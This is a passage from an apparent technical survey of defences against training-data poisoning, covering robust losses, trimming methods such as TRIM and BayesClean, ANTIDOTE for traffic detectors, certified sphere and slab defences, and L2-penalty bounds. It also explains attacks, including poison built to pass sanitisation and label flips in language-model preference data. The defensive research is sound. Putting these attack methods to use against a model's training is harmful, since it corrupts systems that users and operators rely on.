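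Pensia and colleagues propose sanitising the data by filtering the inputs, then fitting with Huber's loss. Their filter removes records until the spread of the remaining inputs is about what the defender expects in every direction. For Gaussian inputs with known covariance, they prove that the part of the error due to corruption grows only slightly faster than ε, even when the attacker corrupts inputs and labels together. With an unknown covariance, the proven rate worsens to √ε. Both results assume that the noise in the genuine labels is independent of the inputs.

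Tukey's loss can resist extreme inputs without a filter, because a record far enough from the line has no pull on it, whatever the record's input. With k = 4.685, the total loss is lowest at a slope of 1 in all five rows of the table. That minimum can be hard to find, because the loss is not convex and the total can have several minima with flat stretches between them. A search that starts from the least-squares slope of −90.2 never moves, because all eleven records lie more than 4.685 from the line and so have no pull.

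### Least trimmed squares

Trimming takes the same idea further by giving a fixed number of records no weight. Rousseeuw introduced least trimmed squares in 1984. It sorts the squared residuals from smallest to largest and minimises the sum of the h smallest:

r₍₁₎² + r₍₂₎² + … + r₍ₕ₎².

According to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026), a typical choice is to keep 75% of the records so that the fit can withstand up to 25% outlying records.

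Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, study a version of the method that adds a fixed penalty μ for each dropped record instead of fixing the number dropped. Dropping a record lowers the objective when its loss r²/2 exceeds μ, so each record contributes the smaller of r²/2 and μ. This is a redescending loss with an abrupt cut-off. With μ = 8, for example, a record with a residual of 3.9 has its full squared-loss influence on the fit, and one with a residual of 4.1 has none.

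The minimum is again hard to find. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Practitioners mostly use heuristics that alternate between choosing the records and fitting the line. Meng and colleagues point out that these heuristics can end far from the best solution, and that the statistical guarantees hold only for the best solution. Their own exact method came within 1% of a proven optimum in one minute on 5,000 synthetic records with 20 features, while competing methods failed to do so in an hour. But the computation it needs in the worst case grows as n^(p+1) for n records and p features, so heuristics remain the realistic option for models with hundreds of features.

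Trimming can also fail well below its theoretical limit. *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression* (2025) describes an example with 160 highly correlated points, of which 30% were contaminated. Least trimmed squares can in theory tolerate almost 50% contamination, but the outliers distorted its fitted line as badly as they distorted the ordinary least squares line. The paper promotes a rival estimator, so its example shows that such failures are possible but is not evidence that they are common.

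### The TRIM algorithm

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted trimming to poisoned regression. Their algorithm, TRIM, assumes n genuine records and p poisoned ones, and the defender has to supply p. It runs as follows:

1. Pick n of the n + p records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all n + p records under this fit.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
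4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept records stops falling.

TRIM always stops, because neither reselecting records nor refitting the model can raise the loss on the kept records, and there are only finitely many ways to choose which records to keep. In the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, it stopped within a few dozen rounds.

TRIM may stop at a fit that is worse than an undefended one. Suppose TRIM is run on the ten genuine records and the six forged ones at (10, 0), with the number of forged records correctly set to six. If the first random sample contains genuine records 1 to 6 and four forged ones, the first slope is 0.19. All six forged records then have residuals of 1.9, while those of the genuine records range up to 8.1. TRIM keeps the six forged records and genuine records 1 to 4, and refits to a slope of 0.05. The next round selects the same ten records, so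 TRIM stops. An undefended fit would have given 0.39, which is closer to the true slope.

A luckier first sample leads to the correct answer. If it contains genuine records 4 to 10 and three forged ones, the first fit has a slope of 0.55. Every genuine record then fits better than any forged one, and the next fit has a slope of exactly 1. Running TRIM from several random samples and keeping the result with the lowest loss would help here.

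### What TRIM guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for the best possible choice of n records and parameters. The argument takes two steps. The n genuine records are themselves one of the available choices, so the best choice has a loss no higher than that of a model trained on clean data. At most p of the chosen records are poisoned, so at least n − p are genuine. Their squared errors add up to no more than the total for all n chosen records, and averaging over n − p records instead of n raises the average by a factor of at most n/(n − p). So, without a penalty term,

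average squared error on those n − p genuine records ≤ n/(n − p) × average squared error of the clean model.

The bound holds however the attacker made the poison. Jagielski and colleagues give the factor as 1.25 for 20% poisoning, by which they mean 20 poisoned records for every 100 genuine ones, or 16.7% of all records. If ε is the fraction of all records that are poisoned, the factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.33 at ε = 20% and grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

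The guarantee is weaker than the factor suggests because it applies only to the best possible choice, and TRIM may find a worse one, as it did when it stopped at 0.05. It also covers only n − p of the genuine records. Suppose 20 of 100 genuine patients need unusual doses, and an attacker adds 20 forged patients. The trimmed fit may keep the forged patients and drop the 20 genuine patients with unusual doses. The bound then holds for the other 80 genuine patients, but nothing limits the error for the 20 who were dropped. Jagielski and colleagues argue that a large genuine subset should resemble the whole when there is little poison. This is plausible for a random subset, but the attacker can influence which records the fit drops.

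TRIM needs p because the residuals alone do not show how many points are poisoned. Suppose an attacker replaces two of the sensor readings, the 1 and the 2, with 1,000 each. Trimming two readings gives a mean of 5.875, but trimming only one leaves a forged reading at full weight in the squared loss, and the mean is 116.3. Trimming too many is safer in this example, but in general it discards the genuine records that are hardest to fit, which makes the model less accurate for similar cases. A defender rarely knows p and has to choose whether to risk trimming too few points or too many.

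### The 2018 experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on 1,400 records from each of three datasets, predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans and house prices. The poison fraction ranged from 4% to 20%. The attack adjusted the inputs and labels of the poisoned records, within the normal range of the data, to raise the model's error. Without a defence, it raised the mean squared error by up to 155.7 times. At 20% poison, it changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the warfarin patients under one of the models.

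Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with four older methods. The first was regression with Huber's loss. The second was RANSAC, which fits models to random samples of the data and rejects a model if too many of the other records lie far from it. The third was "Reject on Negative Impact", the sanitisation method in NIST's 2019 draft. The fourth was a robust regression method by Chen and colleagues, which relies on strong assumptions that these datasets do not meet. Its results varied widely, with errors up to 63,087 times those of an undefended model, and Jagielski and colleagues left it out of their graphs. The results below are for TRIM and the other three methods on house prices, using linear regression with a penalty on large parameters.

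| Defence | Error relative to the clean model |
|---|---|
| None | 60 times |
| Huber's loss | about 198 times |
| Reject on Negative Impact | about 71 times |
| RANSAC | 4.7 times |
| TRIM | within 1% |

None of the older methods was consistently effective, and two of those in the table did worse than no defence. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the poison resembling genuine data. Huber's loss and RANSAC are designed for outliers, and "Reject on Negative Impact" misses records that each do little harm. Huber's loss may also have done poorly because it capped genuine records, as in the small example with six forged records, but the experiments did not test this.

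TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the clean model's, or below it, for both main types of regression on all three datasets. However, the conditions were favourable, because TRIM received the true number of poisoned records and the attacker optimised the poison against an undefended model. The experiments therefore show that TRIM stops strong attacks designed without it in mind, but not how well it works against an attacker who expects trimming.

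Poison that looks ordinary is also a problem for databases that use regression to predict where a record is stored. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), the poisoned keys sit next to legitimate ones, within the normal range, which makes them hard to counter with Huber's loss or RANSAC. They slowed lookups by a factor of up to 1.6.

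### Attacks that trade damage for inconspicuousness

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) tests an attacker who also tries to avoid detection. The attack tries to raise the model's error while keeping the poisoned records close to what a clean model would predict. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much weight the attacker gives to damage. At 1 the attacker aims only for damage, and at 0.1 almost entirely for stealth. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

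They used four datasets, on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, each with 253 to 9,868 training records. The poison fraction ranged from 0 to 45%. They tested TRIM, Huber's loss and SEVER, which filters records by their gradients, and measured the percentage by which each defence lowered the test error compared with an undefended model. A negative figure means the defence raised the error.

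At a damage weight of 0.1, the figure was negative for most defences. Even against attacks that aimed only at damage, some defences helped only at low poison fractions, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. Huber's loss performed poorly at every damage weight on all datasets except the appliances dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data, where most defences performed poorly too.

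Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show TRIM failing on synthetic data. Although they gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned records, it began to miss some of them at a poison fraction of about 24%. In another example, it rejected several genuine records and none of the poisoned ones. They believe that a large amount of poison shifts the model so far that genuine records have larger errors than poisoned ones. TRIM fails in the same way in the example where it settles on a slope of 0.05.

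Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the records, whatever the true poison fraction, which makes some defences look worse than they need to. At 5% poison, TRIM had to discard genuine records amounting to at least 35% of the dataset. Against an inconspicuous attack that does little damage, this loss alone could make the defended model worse than the undefended one. It is a less convincing explanation for the failures at high poison fractions, where a 40% rate is close to correct.

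The 2026 results also do not contradict those of 2018. Jagielski and colleagues stopped at 20% poison and gave TRIM the right number, while most of the clear failures in 2026 occurred at higher fractions or with the wrong number. Together, the experiments support using TRIM when there is little poison and the defender has a good estimate of the amount.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that does not need the number of poisoned records. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted label μ with standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is the sum of the estimated label noise and the uncertainty about the parameters. Poison that does not follow the genuine pattern raises the noise estimate, so σ grows with the amount of poison, which makes genuine records less likely to fall outside the accepted range.

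BayesClean accepts records within 0.5σ of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects the rest. In their experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rejected the flagged records. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poison fractions and better than most above 20% to 30%, including against inconspicuous attacks. The DUTI method also did well on every dataset except Boston, but it relies on a small set of records that the defender knows to be clean.

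Some of BayesClean's advantage may come from its stricter cut-off. If the errors are Gaussian and σ is accurate, only about 38% of genuine records lie within 0.5σ of the prediction, so BayesClean may discard more data than the 40% imposed on its rivals. A fairer test would vary the rejection rates of all the defences.

The published formula also differs from the description, which says that a label y is accepted if it lies within 0.5σ of μ. The formula accepts y if |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ|. If μ is 2 and σ is 1, the described rule accepts labels from 1.5 to 2.5, but the formula accepts labels from −2.5 to 2.5. Users of BayesClean would need to check which rule the code applies.

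More importantly, the attacker in these experiments did not know about BayesClean, and the method has no proof of how much poison it can withstand. An attacker who knew the rule could place poisoned records just inside the accepted range. BayesClean also scores the records once and removes some before the final fit, so it is a form of sanitisation and does not limit the influence of the poisoned records it accepts.

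### Trimming by possible effect

TRIM and BayesClean both judge a record by how badly it fits, so an inconspicuous attacker makes poisoned records fit well. A defender can instead drop the records that could do the most damage if they were false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies this to language models trained on pairs of answers, where a label marks the better answer in each pair and the attacker can swap some of the labels.

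The method, Trim-K, scores each pair by how much swapping its label could change the training gradient. It then drops the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to identify the swapped labels. No remaining pair can change the gradient more than the pair ranked K + 1 could, so making a swapped label look plausible does not help the attacker.

This protection has a drawback even when there is no attack, because dropping the pairs with the most influence on training generally makes the average gradient differ from that of the full clean dataset. The proven bounds concern the worst case and do not predict which defence will do best against a particular attack. The defender also has to choose K.

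## Constraints on data, directions and parameters

A robust loss weights each record by how well it fits the model, so poisoned records that fit well keep their influence. A constraint applies regardless of fit. A constraint on the data admits only points from a chosen region, which bounds the loss of any accepted point under a given model. A constraint on directions applies to models that summarise data by the directions in which it varies, and it bounds how far a minority of extreme points can turn those directions. A constraint on the parameters caps their size, which bounds the distance between any two models the learner could produce.

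### Directions in network traffic

Internet providers carry traffic between their sites over shared links. Lakhina and colleagues built a detector of unusual traffic that needs only the total volume on each link, which it records every five minutes as part of a single vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which these vectors vary most, and the detector treats those directions as the pattern of normal traffic. On Abilene, a US research network, four directions captured most of the variance. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of a new vector's residual, the part that these directions cannot reproduce, exceeds a threshold.

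In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed how to poison this detector and proposed a defence. Their attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic, and during the training period sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The volume of chaff varies, so it adds variance in the direction of that route. With enough chaff, PCA includes this direction in its pattern of normal traffic, so the later flood leaves little residual.

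The defence, ANTIDOTE, uses Rubinstein's robust version of PCA, which measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the variance. For numbers r₁ to r_T,

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r₁, …, r_T)|.

For Gaussian data, the median absolute deviation (MAD) multiplied by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation. ANTIDOTE looks for the unit vector v that maximises this scaled MAD for the projected data v·x₁, …, v·x_T.

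Suppose a network has two links with independent Gaussian traffic, with a standard deviation of 10 on link A and 2 on link B. PCA's main direction is link A. An attacker adds 100 units to link B in a tenth of the time slots. The standard deviation on B rises from 2 to 30, so PCA's main direction turns 90 degrees to link B, and a later flood on B leaves no residual. The scaled MAD on B rises only from 2 to 2.3. The direction with the greatest scaled MAD turns about 15 degrees, and the residual still contains about 97% of a flood on B.

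No efficient method finds the direction with the greatest MAD exactly. ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, an algorithm by Croux and colleagues that starts from one direction and tries a grid of angles between it and each coordinate axis. It keeps the best direction and repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. After the final round, it removes the variation along the chosen direction from the data and searches for the next one.

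ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold. The original threshold assumed Gaussian residuals, but the real residuals had more extreme values. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, to the squared lengths of the residuals and sets the threshold at a high quantile of this distribution. It estimates the distribution's centre from the median of the squared lengths and its width from their MAD, so a few huge residuals in the training data cannot raise the threshold very far.

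### ANTIDOTE under attack

Nelson (2010), a co-author of ANTIDOTE, describes the experiments in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. The Abilene data covered 144 routes between 12 sites. The experimenters trained the detectors on one week of poisoned traffic from August 2004, then tested them on the following week by simulating a flood on every route in each of the 2,016 five-minute slots. They chose these two weeks because the original detector missed the fewest floods in them.

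Without chaff, the original detector caught 96.3% of the floods. An attacker who saw only the link they controlled, and added chaff when that link was already busy, reduced this to 72% by raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%. A hypothetical attacker who knew all present and future traffic in the network reduced it to 62% with the same amount of chaff, and to less than 10% with about 30% chaff. ANTIDOTE missed roughly half as many floods as the original detector at any amount of chaff. This implies it caught about 86% of floods at 10% chaff against the attacker who saw only one link.

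These rates depend on the alarm threshold, so Nelson also compared the detectors across all thresholds. ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than PCA when there was no chaff, but better at 5% chaff. Above 20% chaff, PCA came close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE's performance remained relatively stable.

An attacker can instead increase the chaff a little every week. The detector retrains weekly without the time slots it flagged, but a poisoned detector flags less of the next week's chaff. Nelson tested this on simulated traffic, because the real traffic changed too much between weeks for PCA to work consistently even without poison. When the attacker raised traffic on the target's links by 5% a week, PCA missed half of the floods after three weeks. With increases of 2% a week, it missed more than half after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed less than 20%. Faster increases were effective against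 ANTIDOTE at first, but then it began to reject so much of the chaff that the attack became less effective.

The comparison favours ANTIDOTE because the all-knowing attacker optimised the chaff against PCA, and nobody in these experiments optimised an attack against ANTIDOTE itself. The chaff optimised against PCA had little effect on ANTIDOTE. Nelson found that the crudest scheme, which adds a constant amount of chaff at random times, worked as well against ANTIDOTE as the more informed ones. This scheme shifted about half of the time slots, which is the breakdown point of the MAD. The breakdown point is a fraction of slots, but the attacker is mainly constrained by the volume of chaff. An attacker who knows about ANTIDOTE could therefore spread the same volume over more slots. Even so, the random scheme did much less damage to ANTIDOTE than the informed schemes did to PCA.

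### Regions for training points

For a classifier, the defender can restrict the training data directly. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) study defences that discard every training point outside a feasible set F and train as usual on the rest. This is data sanitisation, but its guarantee depends on how much harm the accepted points can do, not on catching the poison.

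They define two regions for data with label y = +1 or −1. μ_y is the centre of the class with label y, and μ₋y is the centre of the other class.

- The sphere accepts a point (x, y) if it is close enough to the centre of its class: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.
- The slab measures distance only along the line between the two centres: |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y.

The sphere limits the distance in every direction. But in data with many features, a sphere large enough to hold most genuine points may also reach the centre of the other class, so an attacker could put points labelled positive among the genuine negatives. The slab prevents this by limiting how far a point can lie towards the other class, but it leaves all other directions free. The experiments used both together.

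The classifier is a support vector machine, which predicts the sign of the score θ·x. Its loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(θ·x)), which is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. A misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate.

The attacker sees the n clean points and the defence, then adds εn poisoned points. Because ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, 2.9% of the combined training set is poisoned when ε is 3%, and 23.1% when ε is 30%. If the region is fixed in advance, the bound follows in four steps.

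1. With enough data and a suitably regularised model, the loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training points.
2. No loss is negative, so the total loss on the clean points is at most the total loss on the clean and accepted poisoned points together.
3. The learner chooses the parameters that minimise the combined total. This total is therefore no higher than it would be at any other θ that one cares to name.
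4. For a named θ, the attacker can do no more damage than by placing all εn points where the loss under θ is highest within F.

After any attack, the average loss on clean data is therefore at most

U(θ) = (average clean loss under θ) + ε · (highest loss under θ of any point in F).

The bound holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that makes it smallest. The bound relies on the approximation in step 1 and on the assumption that the region does not remove clean points that matter much to the fit.

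In an example with a single feature, clean positives lie between 1 and 3, clean negatives lie between −3 and −1, and the class centres are 2 and −2. At θ = 1, every clean point has zero loss. If the sphere has a radius of 1, every accepted point also has zero loss, so U is zero and no attack can raise the clean loss. If the radius is 4, the attacker can place a positively labelled point at −2, where the loss is 3. With ε = 3%, the bound becomes 0.03 × 3 = 0.09, so the attack can make the model misclassify at most 9% of the clean points. With ε = 30%, the bound at θ = 1 is 0.9, which is almost useless.

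Steinhardt and colleagues compute the bound with an algorithm that alternates between finding the worst accepted point for the current θ and adjusting θ to reduce U. The smallest U it reaches is the certificate, and the worst points it finds form an actual attack. For convex losses and a fixed region, the combined training loss under this attack approaches the certificate as the dataset grows. A wide gap between the two would mean that either the certificate was too pessimistic or the attack was too weak.

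### What the certificates showed

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender has. They tested this defence on MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 of dogs and fish. With 30% poison, the certificates guaranteed an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. The strongest attack they tried reached only 4% error.

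On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of defence. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. These words enlarge the region that the defence accepts without moving the two class centres further apart, so the attacker has many places to put poison. For text, the certified limits on damage were also much higher than the damage the attacks achieved, partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts, which a real review cannot have.

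The certificates therefore depend on the dataset as much as on the defence. Because computing U requires the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for assessing defences during design rather than as a guarantee for a deployed system.

### When poison shapes the region

A real defender usually has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. Suppose a class has 100 clean points and the attacker adds 30 copies of one forged point. The estimated centre moves 30/130 of the way towards the forged point. The forged point can then lie up to 1.3r from the true centre and still fall within a sphere of radius r around the estimated centre. With only three copies, the limit is 1.03r.

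The slab is easier to manipulate because it depends on the line between the centres. Shifting one centre rotates the line, and the rotated slab can accept points that the original would have rejected by a wide margin. The table gives the error rates that Steinhardt and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Poison added | No attack | Attack with true centres | Attack with centres from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
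| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

The guarantee also becomes weaker when the region depends on the poison. In step 4 of the derivation, the region was fixed, so the attacker's best plan was to put every point in its worst spot. Now the attacker may need some points to move the region and others to exploit the move, so the calculation has to consider all the points together. A mixture of two attacks can also fall outside the region it creates, even if each attack stays inside its own. The proof that the certificate and the attack converge no longer applies, and the remaining bound is higher because it has to allow for every region the attacker could produce.

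At 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with estimated centres. Above that, the defender needs a region that the attacker cannot move. One option is to estimate the centres robustly or from a small trusted set. Another is to accept only documents made up of words from an approved list that does not depend on the training data. The attacker can still combine the approved words freely, so a fixed region is useful only if it is also tight.

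### Attacks designed to pass

The same three researchers, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), then built attacks to get past five defences, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab defences, with centres estimated from the poisoned data. The other three removed, respectively, points with a high loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data.

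Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. These attacks succeeded against each of the five defences. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested evaded them.

One of the new attacks first chooses decoy parameters, which give a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean data. It then searches the region for poisoned points whose loss gradients cancel those of the clean points at the decoy, so that training ends up near it. The attacker can also require the poisoned points to have a low loss under the decoy. The poisoned model then fits them well, so a defender who removes high-loss points will miss them.

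Outlier detectors failed for a different reason. They ordinarily look for points that went wrong independently of one another, but an attacker can coordinate all the poison. For example, a detector that removes points far from their five nearest neighbours will accept a forged point if the attacker surrounds it with near-copies. Koh and colleagues proved that such clustering does not limit the attacker in a simplified setting, where the learner is a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression and the region of allowed points for each class is fixed and convex. Any parameters that the attacker can reach with many different points can then be reached with copies of just two, one per class, using no more poison. If the defender deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little noise to the copies.

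Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on regularisation. It reduces the effect of any single point, but increasing it can make the model easier to poison because the model becomes less able to fit the poisoned points. This may be because, under the hinge loss, a point stops influencing training once the model classifies it correctly with a margin of 1. A flexible model may fit the poisoned points this well without changing many other predictions, as largely happened on the image datasets in 2017, but a strongly regularised model may never do so, leaving the poisoned points to continue influencing it.

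### Does a cap on each point help?

A defender can argue that even a successful attack must keep its poisoned points inside the region, which limits the harm each one can do. Koh and colleagues support part of this argument. They call the distance limit essential because without it an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, the datasets for which the earlier certificates had been good, their attack also did little damage. It had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7 and raised the error on Dogfish only from 1% to 8%.

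On the text datasets, the harm per poisoned point was limited but still large. Each percentage point of added poison raised the error by about 7 percentage points on Enron and nearly 6 on IMDB. The cap in U is the highest loss of any accepted point, which can be many times the loss of a typical clean point. The attacker can also concentrate all the poison at one or two of the most harmful locations.

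The reply therefore holds only where the region is small compared with the distance between the classes. A defender can shrink the region, but this removes more genuine data and makes it less plausible that the removals are harmless. The experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the strength of regularisation. A less informed attacker would probably do less damage, but a defender who relies on the attacker's ignorance no longer has a guarantee.

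### A limit on parameter size

A constraint on the parameters needs no assumption about the data. Suppose the learner may only choose parameters with ‖θ‖ ≤ R, so that they lie in a ball of radius R around zero. Let θ be the model fitted to clean data and θ′ the model fitted to poisoned data. By the triangle inequality,

‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ + ‖θ′‖ ≤ 2R.

This holds for every attack, even one that replaces the whole training set, whereas a penalty only discourages large parameters.

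The same generality makes the guarantee weak. The bound is 2R whether the attacker controls one record or all of them. It also allows θ′ = −θ, which reverses the sign of every score and so every prediction of a linear classifier. Making R smaller does not prevent this, because the sign of a score does not depend on the length of θ.

In the regression example with ten genuine records and a true slope of 1, one forged record at (60, −6,000) moved the least-squares slope to −90.2. If the learner restricts the slope to between −R and R, with R = 2, the poisoned fit has a slope of −2. Setting R = 1 still permits the correct slope, but the forged record moves the fitted slope to −1, which is 2R away. With R = 0.5, the clean and poisoned slopes differ by only 1, but the learner cannot find the correct slope even on clean data.

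Limits on the parameters and the data are more useful in combination. If no accepted input is longer than B and no permitted θ is longer than R, every score lies between −RB and RB. The hinge loss of an accepted point is then at most 1 + RB. Putting the clean model's parameters into the formula for U gives

average clean loss after poisoning ≤ average clean loss before poisoning + ε(1 + RB),

provided that the filter leaves the clean data intact. This bound does shrink with ε. The defender can also compute the added term without seeing the clean data, because R limits the length of the clean model's parameters, whatever they are.

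With 3% poison and RB = 1, the added loss is at most 0.06. With RB = 20, it is at most 0.63, which would allow most of the clean data to be misclassified. A smaller R tightens this bound but can raise the loss even without an attack, because a support vector machine reaches zero loss only if every point scores at least 1 on the correct side. The defender therefore needs an R just large enough to fit the genuine data. If the defender chooses R by comparing values on the collected data, the attacker can influence the choice by adding points that only a model with larger parameters can fit.

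## Penalties on model size

A cap on the parameters requires the defender to decide in advance how large they may be. A penalty instead adds a term to the training objective that grows with the parameters, so their final size depends on the data. Poisoned data can then influence that size, but an L2 penalty can also limit the distortion to an amount that shrinks as the fraction of poisoned data falls, which a cap alone does not do.

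### L2 and L1 penalties

The L2 penalty uses the sum of the squared parameters, ‖θ‖², so training minimises

average loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

With squared loss, the L2 penalty gives ridge regression. The L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the parameters' absolute values, and with squared loss it gives the lasso. The elastic net combines the two penalties. Statisticians use these penalties mainly to help models generalise from clean data. Some penalties also follow from training for the worst distribution near the observed one.

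The L2 penalty pulls each parameter towards zero with a force of λ times the parameter. The force fades as the parameter shrinks, so few parameters reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls with the same force λ whatever the parameter's size, so parameters that the data support only weakly end up at exactly zero. The lasso, which uses the L1 penalty, also selects features, because an input feature whose parameter is zero has no effect on the prediction.

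### How far poison can move the model

Suppose the loss is convex, no example's gradient is longer than L, and the attacker replaces a fraction ε of the training set. Let θ be the fit to the clean data and θ′ the fit to the poisoned data, both with the same L2 penalty. Bounding the distance between θ and θ′ takes four steps.

1. The slope of the poisoned objective is zero at θ′, because θ′ minimises it.
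2. The clean objective differs from the poisoned one only in the replaced examples. Swapping one gradient of length at most L for another changes the sum by at most 2L, so at θ′ the slope of the clean objective is at most 2εL.
3. The clean objective has a curvature of at least λ in every direction, because the penalty adds λ and a convex loss cannot subtract from it. Its slope is zero at θ, so at a distance d from θ its slope is at least λd.
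4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives λ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 2εL, so

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 2εL/λ.

The same bound holds if the attacker adds examples instead of replacing them, provided that ε is the added examples' share of the final training set. With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and ε = 3%, the parameters can move by at most 2 × 0.03 × 1/0.1 = 0.6. The bound holds for any ε, whereas an estimate from the influence function is reliable only for small ε.

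An attacker can sometimes reach the limit. Suppose 1,000 examples all have the input 1, with 510 labelled +1 and 490 labelled −1, and the learner uses the hinge loss. For θ between −1 and 1, the average loss is 0.51(1 − θ) + 0.49(1 + θ) = 1 − 0.02θ. With λ = 0.1, the fit is θ = 0.2. If the attacker flips 30 of the positive labels, the average loss becomes 1 + 0.04θ and the fit moves by exactly 0.6, to −0.4.

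The bound also means that poisoning can change the score θ·x of an individual input x by at most 0.6 times the length of x. If an input of length 1 has a score above 0.6 under the poisoned model, the clean model would have given it a positive score too. A defender who has only the poisoned model can therefore certify some of its predictions, even against an attack aimed at those inputs.

Raising λ does not necessarily certify more predictions, because it also shrinks the scores. In the example, λ = 1 gives a clean fit of 0.02 and a poisoned fit of −0.04. The parameter moves by only 0.06, but the prediction is still wrong. The prediction changes sign once the attacker flips more than ten labels, whatever the value of λ.

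### When the premises fail

In a linear model, an example's gradient is the slope of the loss multiplied by the input. The hinge and logistic losses have slopes no steeper than 1, so L is the length of the longest input the learner accepts. An image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can have a length of 28. With L = 28, the bound of 0.6 becomes 16.8. Dividing every pixel by 28 restores L = 1, but the model then needs parameters 28 times as large to produce the same scores, which the penalty discourages.

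With squared loss, L has no limit unless the labels are limited too. Take the ten regression records with inputs 1 to 10 and labels equal to their inputs, and fit them by ridge regression with λ = 10 and the loss r²/2. The clean slope is 0.79, already below the correct value of 1. If the attacker adds a record with input 5 and label y, the slope becomes

θ = (385 + 5y)/520.

With the penalty, a false label of −1,000 gives a slope of −8.9, compared with −11.3 without it, and a label of −1,000,000 gives a slope of about −9,615. The penalty reduces the effect of each unit of false label, but an attacker can still move the slope as far as they like with one record.

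Clipping the labels solves this problem. If labels are at most Y in size and inputs have length at most B, the ridge parameter vector has length at most Y/√λ, because a longer one would have a higher penalised loss than the zero vector. Every residual of the fitted model is then at most Y + BY/√λ in size, and the bound holds with L equal to B times that amount. With B = Y = 1 and λ = 0.1, L is about 4.2, and poisoning 3% of the data can move the parameters by at most 2.5.

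The L1 penalty adds no curvature, so step 3 does not hold for it. In the example with 1,000 labels, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.03 gives θ = 0 on the clean data. θ is still 0 after 24 labels are flipped, but it is −1 after 26. The elastic net does have a bound of this kind, because its L2 part adds curvature.

Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, because their loss can curve downwards more than the penalty curves upwards. An L2 penalty may still help a network in practice, but this argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

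### A penalty is not a constraint under attack

Textbooks often treat a penalty and a limit on the norm as interchangeable, which is correct for a convex loss and one fixed dataset. If the penalised fit has norm R, minimising the loss subject to ‖θ‖ ≤ R gives the same fit. But the defender sets λ or R before the attacker acts, and the two fits can differ once the attacker changes the data. The table shows this for the 1,000 labels.

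| Labels flipped | L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | Constraint, size of θ at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 11 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| 30 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 100 | −1 | −0.2 |

The penalised fit moves steadily and goes well past its original size. The constrained fit does not move for the first nine flips, then jumps from one end of its range to the other between the ninth and the eleventh. The penalty therefore protects better against a small amount of poison, in that the parameter moves gradually, while the constraint limits the damage from a large amount. Both predictions change sign at the same point.

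With the hinge loss, a penalty does impose a cap of its own. At θ = 0 every example has a loss of 1, so the objective is 1 whatever the data. The best fit cannot have a higher objective, and its penalty alone cannot exceed 1. Hence

(λ/2)‖θ‖² ≤ 1, which gives ‖θ‖ ≤ √(2/λ).

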